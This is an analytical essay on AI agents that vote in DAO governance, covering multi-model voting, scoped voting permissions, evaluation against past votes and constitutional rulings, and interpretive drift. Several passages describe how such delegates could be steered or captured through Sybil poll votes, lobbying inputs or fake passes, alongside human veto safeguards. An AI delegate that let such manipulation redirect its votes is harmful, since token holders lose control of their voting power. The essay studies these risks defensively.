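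Karim notes that the system could easily use more than three models. If 25 models judged independently and each was right 70 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. But if all the models shared one judgment in half the cases, the majority would be right only 70 percent of the time in those cases, and adding more models could not raise its overall accuracy above 85 percent.

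Cybergov's three voting models are unlikely to be independent, since they all read the same cleaned version of the proposal. Suppose a team's proposal requests $200,000, including $150,000 for work already finished. If the cleaning model omits that detail, all three voting models will evaluate the request as $200,000 for new work, and so would a fourth model given the same text.

Language models also learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same tendencies, such as trusting a fluent and confident pitch. Karim thinks their tendency to be agreeable is dangerous and instructs all three to resist it. In the faulty referendum, all three reasoned alike and abstained because the proposal was a correction notice with nothing to decide. But this was an easy case, and they may have agreed simply because they read the notice correctly. One vote is not enough to tell how often they make the same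 mistakes.

Karim could measure this by testing the models on past proposals whose results are known, such as grants where the team either delivered or didn't. If two models were each wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 percent of proposals. If they shared one judgment on half the proposals and erred independently on the rest, both would be wrong on 19.5 percent.

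The different directives may make the models less alike, but they also change what a majority means. Balthazar might support an expensive marketing campaign because it would improve Polkadot's market position, while Caspar might oppose it because it would drain the treasury, and both could be right by their own standards. A two-to-one result would then be a compromise between policies that Karim selected. That may be a sensible way to vote, but the 78.4 percent figure does not apply to it, because that figure assumes a jury answering one question that has a correct answer.

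The application's voting rule could also reduce wrong votes. Cybergov would vote for or against only if at least two of its three models agreed, and would otherwise abstain. Suppose each model independently votes the right way 70 percent of the time, votes the wrong way 20 percent of the time, and abstains 10 percent of the time. Cybergov would then vote the right way 78.4 percent of the time and the wrong way 10.4 percent of the time, which is slightly more than half the error rate of a single model.

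One commenter suggested requiring all three models to agree before Cybergov supported more business-development proposals, since the treasury had already funded many. If the models were independent, were right 70 percent of the time and never abstained, this would cut the share of bad proposals it supported from 21.6 percent to 2.7 percent, but also cut the share of good ones from 78.4 percent to 34.3 percent. That might suit a DAO that is short of money, but probably not one trying to attract new projects.

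### Agents that take in other people's opinions

Cybergov's models judge a proposal mainly from its text. An agent from DeGov, which makes governance software for DAOs, also considers what other people think. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025) explains that holders delegate to the agent as they would to a person, and it votes automatically before the deadline. The agent always appears first in the list of delegates, which may attract holders who do not compare them.

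DeGov's agent bases its votes on the proposal's content, community comments and poll sentiment, and publishes its reasoning, according to DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*. The post names ENS and Lazy Summer Protocol as live uses, but does not mention how many votes the agent holds or how it has voted. Tally's *Test* (2025) is a trial proposal to add forum discussions to the agent's existing inputs, which it lists as Twitter polls, Twitter comments and on-chain voting data. The proposal passed, but that is weak evidence that DeGov made the change.

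Using public opinion can make an agent more representative, but it also brings back the danger of Sybil attacks. Someone with 100 Twitter accounts can vote 100 times in a poll, which may influence how the agent uses other people's tokens. If the agent instead uses on-chain voting data and tends to follow the side that is ahead, it will add to the influence of large holders who vote early.

GoverNoun, the other AI agent in the Polkadot program, collects arguments rather than poll votes. Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application* calls it "lobbyable" because anyone can submit arguments and evidence about a proposal. The agent is supposed to show which arguments influenced it and keep a permanent public record of them. One well-documented objection could in principle outweigh many repetitive comments, although an organized group could still supply most of the arguments. The application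 says GoverNoun is already live at Nouns, a DAO on Ethereum.

Some operators keep a person or group in a position to intervene. Saxemberg, one of the seven larger delegates in the Polkadot program, votes with a statistical model, not a language model, that it trained to predict how people would vote. Saxemberg's *Decentralized Voices* explains that someone runs the model every Sunday, and that it leans toward rejecting proposals when DOT's price is low. Saxemberg estimates that automation reduced the work from about seven full-time jobs to less than one.

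A group called the Sax Guild can change the model's vote to an abstention, but cannot switch it to the opposite side. This limits what someone could gain by capturing the guild, but still gives the guild a useful defense. In the earlier example of an attack on a treasury, an attacker who had steered an AI delegate with 50 million votes needed just over 10 million more to win. If a guild cancelled the delegate's votes, the attacker would need just over 60 million.

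Event Horizon, which runs a shared pool of voting power at Arbitrum, routes all voting through AI agents so that its team can intervene. It made this change after someone, probably a delegate, used Sybil tactics to disrupt the pool, according to its update on the Arbitrum forum. Members can still tell their agent how to vote, but the agent casts the vote, and the team can stop it if necessary. This makes it easier to block fake participants without asking everyone to prove who they are, but members have to trust the team not to block legitimate votes.

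### A permission that covers only voting

An AI delegate's operator can limit the damage from theft or misuse by giving the agent very few powers. HackQuest's *Regent* describes a prototype, built for a programming competition, that does this with a permission from the token holder's own account. The permission has four limits:

- The agent can call only the function that casts a vote.
- It can do so in only one DAO's voting contract.
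- It can vote only a set number of times.
- The permission expires on a date that the holder chooses.

The holder grants the permission to one agent, an orchestrator, which passes a narrower version to an analyst agent. The analyst has several AI reviewers examine the proposal from different angles inside a trusted execution environment, and another AI decides how to vote. A smart contract checks every permission in the chain before the vote goes through as the holder's own. If the holder revokes the first permission, the later ones also stop working, and the agent's next attempt to vote fails. The developers report testing this on a practice network and recording one vote on a live blockchain.

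An ordinary delegation usually lasts until the holder changes it. Most of Cardano's delegators never switched representatives during the year that Talmon and Elem studied, so a forgotten delegation can last a long time. An expiry date would end it automatically, but turnout would fall again if inattentive holders did not renew. A DAO could choose a period of, say, six months, which would save people work but still make them reconsider occasionally.

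Regent's limits restrict what the agent can do but don't ensure that it judges well, so an agent that can only vote can still approve a proposal to empty the treasury. Revoking the permission stops later votes but does not cancel those already cast. A count of votes is also a crude measure of risk, since one vote on the whole treasury may matter more than 50 on small grants. A permission that excluded proposals above a certain value could control that risk better, but the contract would need a reliable way to calculate each proposal's value.

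### Which agents are in use, and which receive a charter

Few of these designs give the model the charter. Blockful's delegate at ENS is one exception. Another is a set of agents that a team of developers proposed to Project Catalyst, Cardano's grant program. The set would include a "Constitutional Examiner" that checks proposals against Cardano's constitution, a separate tool that suggests votes to representatives, and an agent that votes on its own. Keeping the first two separate would let a representative see that a proposal complies with the constitution but is still a poor use of money.

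| System | What it does | Status | Charter among its described inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybergov | Votes | Voted on Polkadot; foundation's delegation ended in January 2026 | No |
| GoverNoun | Advises and votes | Live at Nouns, according to its developers; same Polkadot program | No |
| Saxemberg's model | Votes; people can cancel | Used on Polkadot in the same program | No, but trained to fit Saxemberg's own guidelines |
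| DeGov Agent | Advises and votes | Live at two DAOs, according to DeGov | No |
| Event Horizon's agents | Vote for members | Used at Arbitrum | No |
| Blockful's ENS delegate | Votes | Blockful ran it on its own servers | Yes |
| Regent | Votes with a limited permission | Prototype | No |
| Cardano Constitutional Examiner | Advises | Proposed | Yes |
| Capponi and colleagues' voter | Votes on past proposals | Simulation | No |

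A model's training data may include a well-known charter, but perhaps not its latest version. This matters especially at Sky, where voters can edit the Atlas every week. An agent meant to apply the charter should retrieve the current text before each vote and save that copy with the other evidence. Cybergov could include this file in its manifest with little extra work, and anyone who disagreed with the vote could then check which rules the models were given.

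## Whether agreement with past votes shows sound interpretation

Researchers usually judge AI voters by comparing their choices with the results of past votes. DAOs publish those results, so the comparison is easy, but it only measures how often an agent picks the winning option. A researcher could instead ask whether the agent votes as a particular member would, whether its votes comply with the charter, or whether the decisions it supports turn out well.

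One vote can score differently on each of these four measures. Suppose an AI delegate had voted for the Cardano Foundation's 2026 request that Cardano's treasury pay for a summit. According to The Block's *Cardano Foundation cancels 2026 summit after treasury funding vote falls just short*, 135 representatives supported the request, 61 opposed it and 24 abstained, and the constitutional committee approved it. But ForkLog put support weighted by stake at about 65 percent, short of the roughly two thirds required.

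| Measure | Score for a vote in favor of the summit |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the outcome | Wrong, because the request failed |
| Agreement with a member's own choice | Right for a member who wanted the summit, wrong for one who did not |
| Fidelity to the charter | Acceptable, because the committee found the request constitutional |
| Good results afterwards | Unknown, because the Foundation cancelled the summit |

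A vote against the summit would also have complied with the constitution, which allowed the spending but did not require it.

Researchers need to know a member's views, not just the vote tally, to measure agreement with that member's own choice. Volunteers in Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian experiment gave their views by choosing between policies. A person could do the same when setting up a delegate like the one Andrew Hall describes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Most studies of DAOs measure only agreement with the outcome of the vote.

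### How Capponi and colleagues tested their agent

Capponi and colleagues took their 3,383 proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Balancer, Aura and Aave supplied 72 percent of them. Nearly a quarter of the proposals concerned "gauge management", which consists mostly of adjustments to financial settings.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two of its four data tools collected the proposal, the votes and the forum's sentiment. The third measured how often each option led during each quarter of the voting period, and whether voting power arrived in sudden jumps. The fourth compared the token's price and the deposits in the DAO's software from three days before a vote to three days after.

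The prompt required the model to seek long-term growth and to assume that its recommendation could change the result. The model also had to treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence, and to count a similar past proposal as a failure if prices or deposits had fallen afterwards.

Capponi and colleagues scored the agent in several ways. Let *w*ᵢ be the voting power of voter *i*, *T* the total voting power used on a proposal, and *N* the number of voters. They calculated:

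- *S* = (sum of *w*ᵢ for voters who chose the winning option) / *T*
- *A* = (sum of *w*ᵢ for voters who chose the agent's option) / *T*
- *H* = (number of voters who chose the agent's option) / *N*

For example, suppose one voter with 70 tokens supports a proposal, two voters with 15 tokens each oppose it, and the agent also opposes it. Then *S* is 0.70, *A* is 0.30 and *H* is 0.67. The agent agreed with most of the voters but not with the outcome.

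The agent matched the outcome on 92.5 percent of all proposals, while the average human voter, among those who voted at least five times, chose the winning option 76.6 percent of the time.

That comparison exaggerates the agent's lead, because the agent's rate is an average over proposals and the human rate is an average over voters. The typical proposal had 145 voters, but some had thousands, and those proposals count heavily in the human average. Capponi and colleagues also give both rates for four types of proposal. Weighting these by the number of proposals of each type gives 92.5 percent for the agent and 88.1 percent for people, which cuts the lead from 15.9 points to 4.4. When Capponi and colleagues weighted agreement by tokens, the averages were almost equal, at 91.2 percent for the agent and 90.8 percent for people.

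The agent did much worse on contested proposals, which the study defines as those where the winning option got no more than 60 percent of the voting power. It matched 54.2 percent of these 156 outcomes, or about 85. Its rate on the other 3,227 proposals must therefore have been about 94.3 percent:

(0.9245 × 3,383 − 0.542 × 156) / 3,227 ≈ 0.943

The agent was right on 58.1 percent of the 118 contested proposals that the study classes as binary. With so few cases, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters under harder conditions, but they don't report how often human voters were right on the contested proposals.

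The contested data also seem to have a problem. If the winner is the option with the most voting power, no other option can have a larger share, so the average of *A* cannot exceed the average of *S*. Yet the study reports averages of 0.453 for *A* and 0.374 for *S*. Some proposals may have led the vote but failed for lack of a quorum, or the data may record some outcomes incorrectly, so the 54.2 percent figure is less certain than it looks.

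### A rule that always approves

In three quarters of the proposals, the winning option received at least 98 percent of the voting power. When votes are this lopsided, a program can match most past results without reading the proposals. Suppose a DAO passes 95 of 100 proposals and rejects five that would have harmed it. A program that always approves matches 95 percent of the results but misses every harmful proposal. An agent that catches all five but wrongly opposes eight others matches 92 percent, although it would protect the treasury much better.

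Capponi and colleagues do not report how well a program that always approves would have done. The closest figures they give are for binary proposals, where the agent matched the vote 99.1 percent of the time in a group of 2,553 labeled "change = yes" and 63.7 percent of the time in a group of 398 labeled "change = no". A note in the study defines the labels by whether the proposal's text calls for a change, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many proposals passed or how well always approving would have scored. If the labels instead indicated which side won, always approving would have matched 86.5 percent of these votes and the agent 94.3 percent. The agent would also have caught nearly two thirds of the rejections, which would be evidence that it could distinguish proposals that failed from those that passed.

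Lopsided votes are normal on Snapshot. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* covers 127,281 proposals there from 2020 to 2023, in which options that meant approval received about 80 percent of the voting power. The proposer's own vote predicted the result even better. Options the proposer had voted for received a share 58.8 percentage points higher than other options, after adjusting for position and meaning. The proposer's own tokens accounted for about a third of that gap. The gap was only 27 to 33 points in the largest financial protocols, which are probably the better comparison for Aave or Uniswap. A fair evaluation of an AI delegate would therefore also test a program that copies the proposer's vote.

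It can be sensible for voters to approve most proposals, because authors often discuss and revise them before the vote and may drop the ones that people dislike. An agent that agrees with those votes may be right every time, but agreement on easy proposals shows little about how it would handle a bad one.

### What the agent could see

In the main test, the agent voted at the end of the voting period and could see which option was ahead. When it voted at the start, using only the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases, it still matched 91.68 percent of outcomes, down from 92.45 percent, a difference of about 26 proposals. At most 80 of the 134 choices that differed between the two tests could have moved the agent to the winning side.

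This is a good reply to the suspicion that the agent merely copied the leading option. It does not show that agreement on the lopsided votes reflects sound interpretation, because a program that always approves could also match those results without seeing the tally.

Other information could have revealed the result. Some of the voting-pattern formulas use the winning option's total votes, and the market tool covers the three days after a vote. The prompt suggests that the software used the market data to judge earlier proposals, but the study does not explain how the software kept later data on the current proposal out of the decision.

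GPT-4o-mini may also have learned some outcomes in training, because proposals, forum threads and vote tallies are public online. Capponi and colleagues do not separate proposals that closed before the model's training cutoff from those that closed after it. If the agent did equally well on the later proposals, memorization could not explain its score.

Even a perfect version of this test would not show that the agent can interpret a charter, because the prompt never asked it to. In the earlier mapping DAO example, 60 percent of voters could pass a bond purchase that Article 4 forbids. An agent that applied Article 4 correctly would oppose the purchase, and the test would score that as a miss because it differs from the vote.

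### Prices after the vote

Capponi and colleagues also tried to judge the results of decisions the agent had endorsed by checking whether a DAO's token price and deposits rose afterward. They concluded that the agent's voting was "economically valid". In the largest group of proposals, the price rose after 45.9 percent of the choices the agent endorsed and 45.7 percent of those the DAO adopted.

These rates are bound to be similar, because the agent and the DAO made the same choice on 99.1 percent of that group. When they disagreed, the DAO carried out its own choice, so the price change doesn't show what would have happened under the agent's. The two rates differ most in the group where the agent agreed with the DAO least, which consists of 71 proposals with several options. In that group, the price rose after 32.0 percent of the agent's choices and 47.1 percent of the DAO's. The study's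 summary gives a range of 46 to 52 percent for the agent, which omits this result.

Three days is also too short to test whether a decision serves a goal of long-term growth. A security upgrade might prevent a theft two years later without affecting the price that week. Prices rose after slightly fewer than half of the decisions, so the figures are no evidence that either the agent or the voters could pick proposals that would raise the price.

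### Newer models agreed less often

In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) tested three OpenAI models on 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. Their agent scores "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 on fixed criteria, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. If security has a weight of 60 and cost a weight of 40, a "yes" that scores 50 on security and 80 on cost gets 60 × 50 + 40 × 80 = 6,200 points. This beats a "no" that scores 70 on security and 40 on cost, which gets 5,800.

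PowerDAO approved 70 of the proposals and rejected 32. Jansen and Verdot also penalized each model one point for opposing a proposal that the DAO approved and ten points for supporting one that it rejected. The last two rows of the table show penalties calculated the same way for programs that ignore the proposals.

| Model or rule | Approvals matched, of 70 | Rejections matched, of 32 | Overall agreement | Cost |
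|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 56 | 12 | 67% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 24 | 55% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 29 | 52% | 76 |
| Always approve | 70 | 0 | 69% | 320 |
| Always reject | 0 | 32 | 31% | 70 |

A delegate that approved every proposal would agree with the DAO's past votes more often than any of the models do. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's strictness may be preferable where a wrong approval is expensive. GPT-5 has the lowest cost of the three models, but rejecting every proposal would have an even lower cost.

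The newer models may still have been slightly better at distinguishing proposals the DAO approved from those it rejected. Averaging each model's success rate on approvals with its rate on rejections gives 59 percent for GPT-4-mini, 60 for GPT-5-mini and 62 for GPT-5, while a program that ignores the proposals gets 50. These differences are small for a sample of 102. The clearest change is that the newer models rejected more proposals, but we can't tell from the DAO's votes whether the models were too strict or the DAO was too lenient.

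Jansen and Verdot also cite an AI adviser by Chen and colleagues that matched about 97 percent of past decisions. That would be impressive in a DAO that rejects half its proposals, but if the DAO approves 97 percent of them, an adviser that always voted yes would match just as many.

### Testing an agent against Cardano's rulings

No published study appears to have compared an AI agent's readings of a DAO's charter with human rulings. The closest example is the Proposal Examiner, which the Cardano Foundation built with the company Griffin AI. It retrieves relevant parts of Cardano's constitution and assesses whether a proposal complies. Cexplorer's *Cardano Foundation launches Proposal Examiner* reports several cases in which the tool raised constitutional concerns that human reviewers had initially missed, but these successes are hard to interpret without a count of its false alarms.

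The Foundation warns in *Learn more about Cardano Proposal Examiner* that the tool applies one interpretation, with which reasonable people may disagree. The Foundation publishes the tool's reports, according to *AI Analysis for Cardano Governance*, but gives no figure for how often they agree with the constitutional committee.

The committee's rulings would make a better answer key than token votes, because its members judge only constitutionality. DRepTalk's *Constitutional Committee members* lists 156 decided actions since the Eastern Cardano Council, the longest-serving current member, took its seat. That council voted on 147 of them. A test could work like this:

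1. Give the model a proposal, the encoded action and the constitution in force at the time, but not the committee's votes or any commentary.
2. Ask whether the action is constitutional and which clause decides the question.
3. Compare the answer and the clause with each member's published ruling.
4. Repeat the test without the constitution. If the score does not fall, the model was probably not relying on the text.

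The model needs the encoded action because a proposal's description can be wrong. The Cardano Atlantic Council, a group that used to be a member of the committee, once voted six to zero that a proposal was unconstitutional. The proposal was supposed to change the network's cost settings but contained no changes because of a submission error. A model that read only the description could have missed the error.

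Agreement also depends on which version of the constitution the model is given. That ruling applied an interim constitution, which Cardano replaced in early 2025. Intersect's *Updated Cardano Constitution* describes another version that took effect after a vote in January 2026. A model given the current text could disagree with an old ruling that was correct when the committee made it.

Researchers should score "info actions" separately because they have no direct effect on the network. One version of the constitution describes them as neither constitutional nor unconstitutional. But Bitcoinist's *Cardano Developer IOG Flags Unconstitutional Behavior* reports that in June 2025 Input Output, then a committee member, found one budget request submitted as an info action constitutional and another unconstitutional.

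A bigger difficulty is that the committee has rarely opposed a proposal that the voters wanted. *Optimistic Constitutionality* (ptrdsh, 2026) reviews nearly 100 actions and finds that the representatives rejected every proposal the committee found unconstitutional. A model that only predicted popularity could therefore identify all the unconstitutional proposals.

It would make mistakes on proposals that were constitutional but failed anyway, such as the summit. Another example is version 2.3 of the constitution, which CardanoCube lists with five committee votes in favor, two abstentions and none against. A third is a bundle of network changes that included a lower minimum fee for stake pools, whose operators run the network. DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own* explains that both the representatives and the committee supported the bundle, but it got only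 34.5 percent of pool stake when it needed 51 percent.

Researchers would have to write their own examples of the opposite case, a popular proposal that breaks the constitution. The constitution has required a specific recovery plan for every change to a network setting, so they could delete the plan from a popular proposal that complied. Former committee members could then rule on a mix of original and edited proposals without knowing which were edited.

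Researchers should compare the model's score with a human one, such as how often each committee member agreed with the majority of the others. If members agree 90 percent of the time, a model that agrees 88 percent of the time does about as well as a person. Researchers should also compare the model with a program that finds everything constitutional, and run each case several times, since a model's reading of a legal text can vary.

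Old rulings may be in a model's training data, but there are few new ones. DRepTalk counts only eight decided actions for the two members who joined in early September 2026. The edited proposals would also help, though a small set gives only a rough estimate. If a model caught 16 of 20 unconstitutional proposals, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent.

Future rulings could also become less useful. *Optimistic Constitutionality* proposes that members vote yes by default, without commentary, unless they notice a problem or someone alerts them to one. That would save the committee a lot of work, but researchers could no longer assume that a member who voted yes had checked the proposal against the constitution.

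## Interpretive drift

Interpretive drift is a change in how someone applies the same charter text to the same kind of case, without an amendment. For example, an AI delegate's readings of the Cardano constitution may match the committee's in January but not in June. The new reading may be better, but it is a problem because nobody with the authority to change the rules chose it. Members approved the text, and may have picked the delegate for its earlier reading.

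### Telling drift from other changes

The payments DAO's charter allows spending only on "work that benefits the network". Suppose its AI delegate votes against the $80,000 conference in January because $50,000 would buy a banner and a reception. In June, the organizers of another conference submit the same budget, and the delegate votes in favor. Drift is one of five possible explanations for the change in its vote.

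| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Amendment | Members changed the clause between January and June |
| Random variation | The January version, run again on the January proposal, sometimes votes in favor |
| Correction | The January vote rested on an identifiable mistake, such as reading $5,000 for publicity as $50,000 |
| Authorized reinterpretation | A body with the power to interpret the charter published a ruling that publicity counts as work |
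| Drift | The delegate has become more likely to vote in favor, and no amendment, mistake or ruling explains why |

Because a model's answers vary, its reading of a clause is better described by a probability than by a single vote. Let *p* be the chance that the delegate supports the conference, with the charter and the facts held fixed. If *p* is 0.2 in both months, the two votes will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even though there has been no drift. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the reading has drifted, but the two votes will still match 38 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). One pair of votes therefore can't establish drift or rule it out.

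The facts have to stay the same too. If the treasury lost half its value in March, a delegate that also weighs cost could reasonably oppose in June what it supported in January.

Corrections are the hardest changes to separate from drift, because anyone who prefers the new reading will be tempted to call the old one an error. A useful test is whether people on both sides would agree that there was a mistake. They would agree if the delegate had misread a budget or overlooked an article, but the claim that it "used to take too narrow a view of benefit" fails the test because it assumes that the broader view is right. In Hart's terms, most corrections concern the core of a rule, and most drift happens in the penumbra, where the words allow both readings.

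An authorized body can change its interpretation without drifting if it does so openly, as MakerDAO's Facilitators could by publishing a new one. If they had instead quietly begun approving payments they used to refuse, that would have been drift, even though no AI was involved.

### How a reading can change without an amendment

Replacing the model is the most obvious cause of drift. In Jansen and Verdot's tests, GPT-4-mini supported 76 of PowerDAO's 102 proposals and GPT-5 only 27, so an operator who moved from one to the other would have cut the delegate's approvals by almost two thirds without changing its instructions. The tests used criteria rather than a charter, but a charter also leaves the model to judge how much of something is enough. The operator may have little choice about upgrading if the supplier withdraws the old model.

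A small edit to the prompt can do the same. Suppose an operator changes "oppose whatever the charter forbids" to "oppose whatever the charter clearly forbids", hoping to stop the delegate from raising far-fetched objections. The delegate still opposes the token buyback but no longer opposes the conference sponsorship, because the charter doesn't clearly forbid it. The edit now gives proposals the benefit of the doubt in every borderline case, which the operator didn't intend.

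Background data can change while the model and prompt stay fixed. If the software begins to retrieve forum comments that mostly praise marketing, the model may start to treat publicity as work that benefits the network. Unlike the fall in the treasury's value, which changes the facts of the case, the comments affect only how the model understands the clause.

Precedents can gradually change how a delegate interprets its charter. Suppose the delegate approves any event whose publicity share of the budget is at most ten percentage points higher than that of some event it has already approved. It starts with one approved event at 20 percent, so it refuses the conference, which is at 62.5 percent. Over the next year it approves events at 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and then the same conference qualifies. Sky's Atlas warns of this pattern in its passage on small misaligned acts. Chance makes the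 drift worse, since a delegate that approves a doubtful event in one run out of five may then cite that approval as a precedent. Comparing each new case with a fixed set of examples, rather than with its own past approvals, would keep the delegate consistent without causing this drift.

Finally, the operator can decide that the mandate meant something broader than people had assumed, then rebuild the delegate to match. Tests of the model won't reveal a fault, because the model may be doing what its operator now wants.

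### How steadily language models apply rules

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) measured variation between runs on 500 difficult legal questions, each five paragraphs long, in which a model must say which of two parties should win. Each model answered every question 20 times and counted as unstable on a question if its answers were not unanimous. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, so longer reasoning did not eliminate the instability.

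Half of the questions were unstable, but the share of answers that would change on a second try could be much smaller. If a model picks the less usual side 5 percent of the time, there is about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of 20 answers will differ from the rest, but two single answers will differ only 9.5 percent of the time. The questions were also chosen to be hard, so a DAO that mostly votes on routine payments should see less variation, and current models may be steadier than these older ones. Some chance variation is still likely on the few proposals where a charter is ambiguous.

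A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave models two-way questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, varied the wording, and compared the answers with people's judgments. Inconsistency between wordings was widespread. Agreement with people was moderate at best and was strongest in larger models trained to follow instructions. The result supports the concern about prompt edits, since an operator who tidies up a question may get a different answer.

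Some of those models behaved "like stopped clocks", giving nearly the same judgment whatever the scenario. Such a model would appear stable in a test for drift, as would a program that always approves. A stability test therefore needs both cases that the delegate should approve and cases that it should refuse.

When a rule does not cover a case, many models may settle on the same answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam essay questions, using the same materials. The examiners and models agreed where the grading rules prescribed what to do. On points the rules did not settle, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. They disagreed, for example, about whether answers that omitted the decisive legal citation belonged in tier 7 or tier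 4. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the minority's.

Fifteen exam answers are a small sample, and grading an essay is not the same as judging a proposal. Still, the result suggests that drift can occur without an upgrade. If a DAO replaces a rotating committee, on which the minority reading sometimes prevails, with an AI delegate that nearly always takes the majority reading, the application of the charter changes on the day of the replacement. Checking the delegate against other models would not reveal the change, because they would mostly agree. Choosing the model that best matches a human panel would not reveal it either, because that procedure favors whichever reading most of the panel held.

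*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) is closer to a charter's subject matter. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, and like a charter it contains principles that can conflict. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and compared the responses of twelve leading models. Responses violated the spec 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The study attributes such disagreement partly to contradictory principles and ambiguous wording, and also found that models from different developers consistently ranked values differently.

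The twelve models may have disagreed more than the 26 essay graders because these scenarios were built to put values in competition. This likely means that switching to another company's model could change a DAO's votes wherever its charter asks for a balance, such as between growth and a safe reserve. Members could also use the method before any drift occurs, by giving several models a draft clause with 50 invented proposals and rewriting the clause where the models disagree. If all the models agree, members should still ask whether a person could reasonably read the clause another way, as one of the Thai examiners did.

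Asking a model for a single verdict hides that possibility. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) examines what happens when a model reduces an open question to one answer. It discusses Kevin Newsom, a US judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Using a model this way assumes both that a term has one correct ordinary meaning and that the model can supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption, but for a charter the first can be just as doubtful. If a delegate reports only that the sponsorship is "not allowed", members won't know that the decision was close, or that the next version of the model could easily reach the opposite verdict. Instructing the delegate to state the best opposing reading would at least identify the clauses where drift is most likely.

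These studies compare runs, wordings and models rather than successive versions of one working delegate. They give good reason to expect that an upgrade will change some readings of a charter, but they don't show how often, so a DAO would have to measure that for its own charter.

### Measuring a change on 200 cases

Suppose the payments DAO has 200 reference cases, a fixed set of proposals saved with the charter and all the background material the delegate would receive. The operator runs the current version of the delegate on the set repeatedly and finds that, on average, 16 votes (8 percent) change from one run to the next. The operator then runs a new version once, compares it with a run of the old one, and finds that 30 votes (15 percent) differ.

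Some of those 30 changes would have happened anyway. If each case had an 8 percent chance of changing, the count would usually fall between about 8 and 24, and would reach 30 less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The new version has therefore probably changed some readings, but it is still unclear which ones, because any single changed vote could be due to chance. To find out, the operator could run both versions ten times on each of the 30 cases. If the old version supports a case in one of its ten runs and the new version supports it in nine, the reading has almost certainly changed.

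Of the 30 changes, 22 moved toward spending (the old version opposed the proposal and the new one supports it) and 8 moved away. If only chance were involved, each change would be equally likely to go either way, even for a delegate that approves most proposals, because two runs of the same version are interchangeable. The split should then resemble 30 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 22 or more heads is about 0.008, or about 0.016 if equally lopsided results in the other direction are counted.

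Other results show why the number of changes is not enough. Suppose every proposal asks for $50,000.

| Votes changed | Toward spending | Away from spending | Two-sided *p* for direction | Net change in spending supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.016 | +$700,000 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | $0 |
| 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 | +$600,000 |

An alarm based only on the number of changes would not distinguish the top two rows, although members would notice the difference in their treasury. It would also miss the bottom row, where the number of changes is exactly what random variation produces but nearly all of them favor spending. An even split can also hide a shift in interpretation. For example, the new version might have become more generous to conferences and stricter about software audits, so that the changes cancel in total. Sorting the changes by clause and type of proposal would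 reveal such shifts.

The *p* of 0.016 assumes that the cases are independent and that the operator chose which direction to test beforehand. Both assumptions are easy to violate. If 15 of the 22 cases are nearly identical conference sponsorships, one changed view of publicity could explain all 15, and the evidence for a general preference for spending is much weaker than that value would normally indicate. An operator who checks five unrelated directions, such as spending, insiders' proposals and longer contracts, has about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one result this extreme by luck.

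Even a real change in direction may not be drift. Suppose reviewers who don't know which version cast which vote find that the old version misread the budget in 12 of the 22 cases and in none of the other 8. Those 12 changes are corrections, and the other 18 split 10 to 8, which is no evidence of a lean in either direction.

To find the cause, the operator can change one component at a time. Running the new model with the old prompt and saved data isolates the effect of the model, and running the old model with the new prompt isolates the effect of the prompt. If neither change has much effect alone but the two together do, the combination is responsible. This works only if the operator has kept the old components and can still run them.

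### Seven million votes for small holders

The best-documented dispute over a change in an AI delegate's purpose took place at Arbitrum, where people made the change. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) asked the DAO to lend 7 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, to a public voting pool for one year. The tokens were worth about $3.5 million at the time. The stated aim was "enfranchising the tens of thousands of small voters", whose holdings gave them little reason to vote. The DAO approved the loan in September 2024, with another 325,000 ARB in grants for the team and a five-member oversight committee.

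Anyone who passed an identity check could get a free, non-transferable Voter Pass. The pool cast all 7 million votes for whatever the participating pass holders preferred, however few took part. If 12 people voted, each in effect directed the votes of about 583,000 ARB. Event Horizon expected this added influence to attract more voters whenever turnout was low.

The same rule made the pool easy to capture. Even if 12 genuine voters all agreed, an attacker with 13 fake passes could direct all 7 million votes. Event Horizon played down the risk, arguing that 7 million votes could not pass a proposal without wide support from other delegates. As a safeguard, three of the five committee members could turn the pool's vote into an abstention, and the DAO could recall the tokens through an ordinary off-chain poll.

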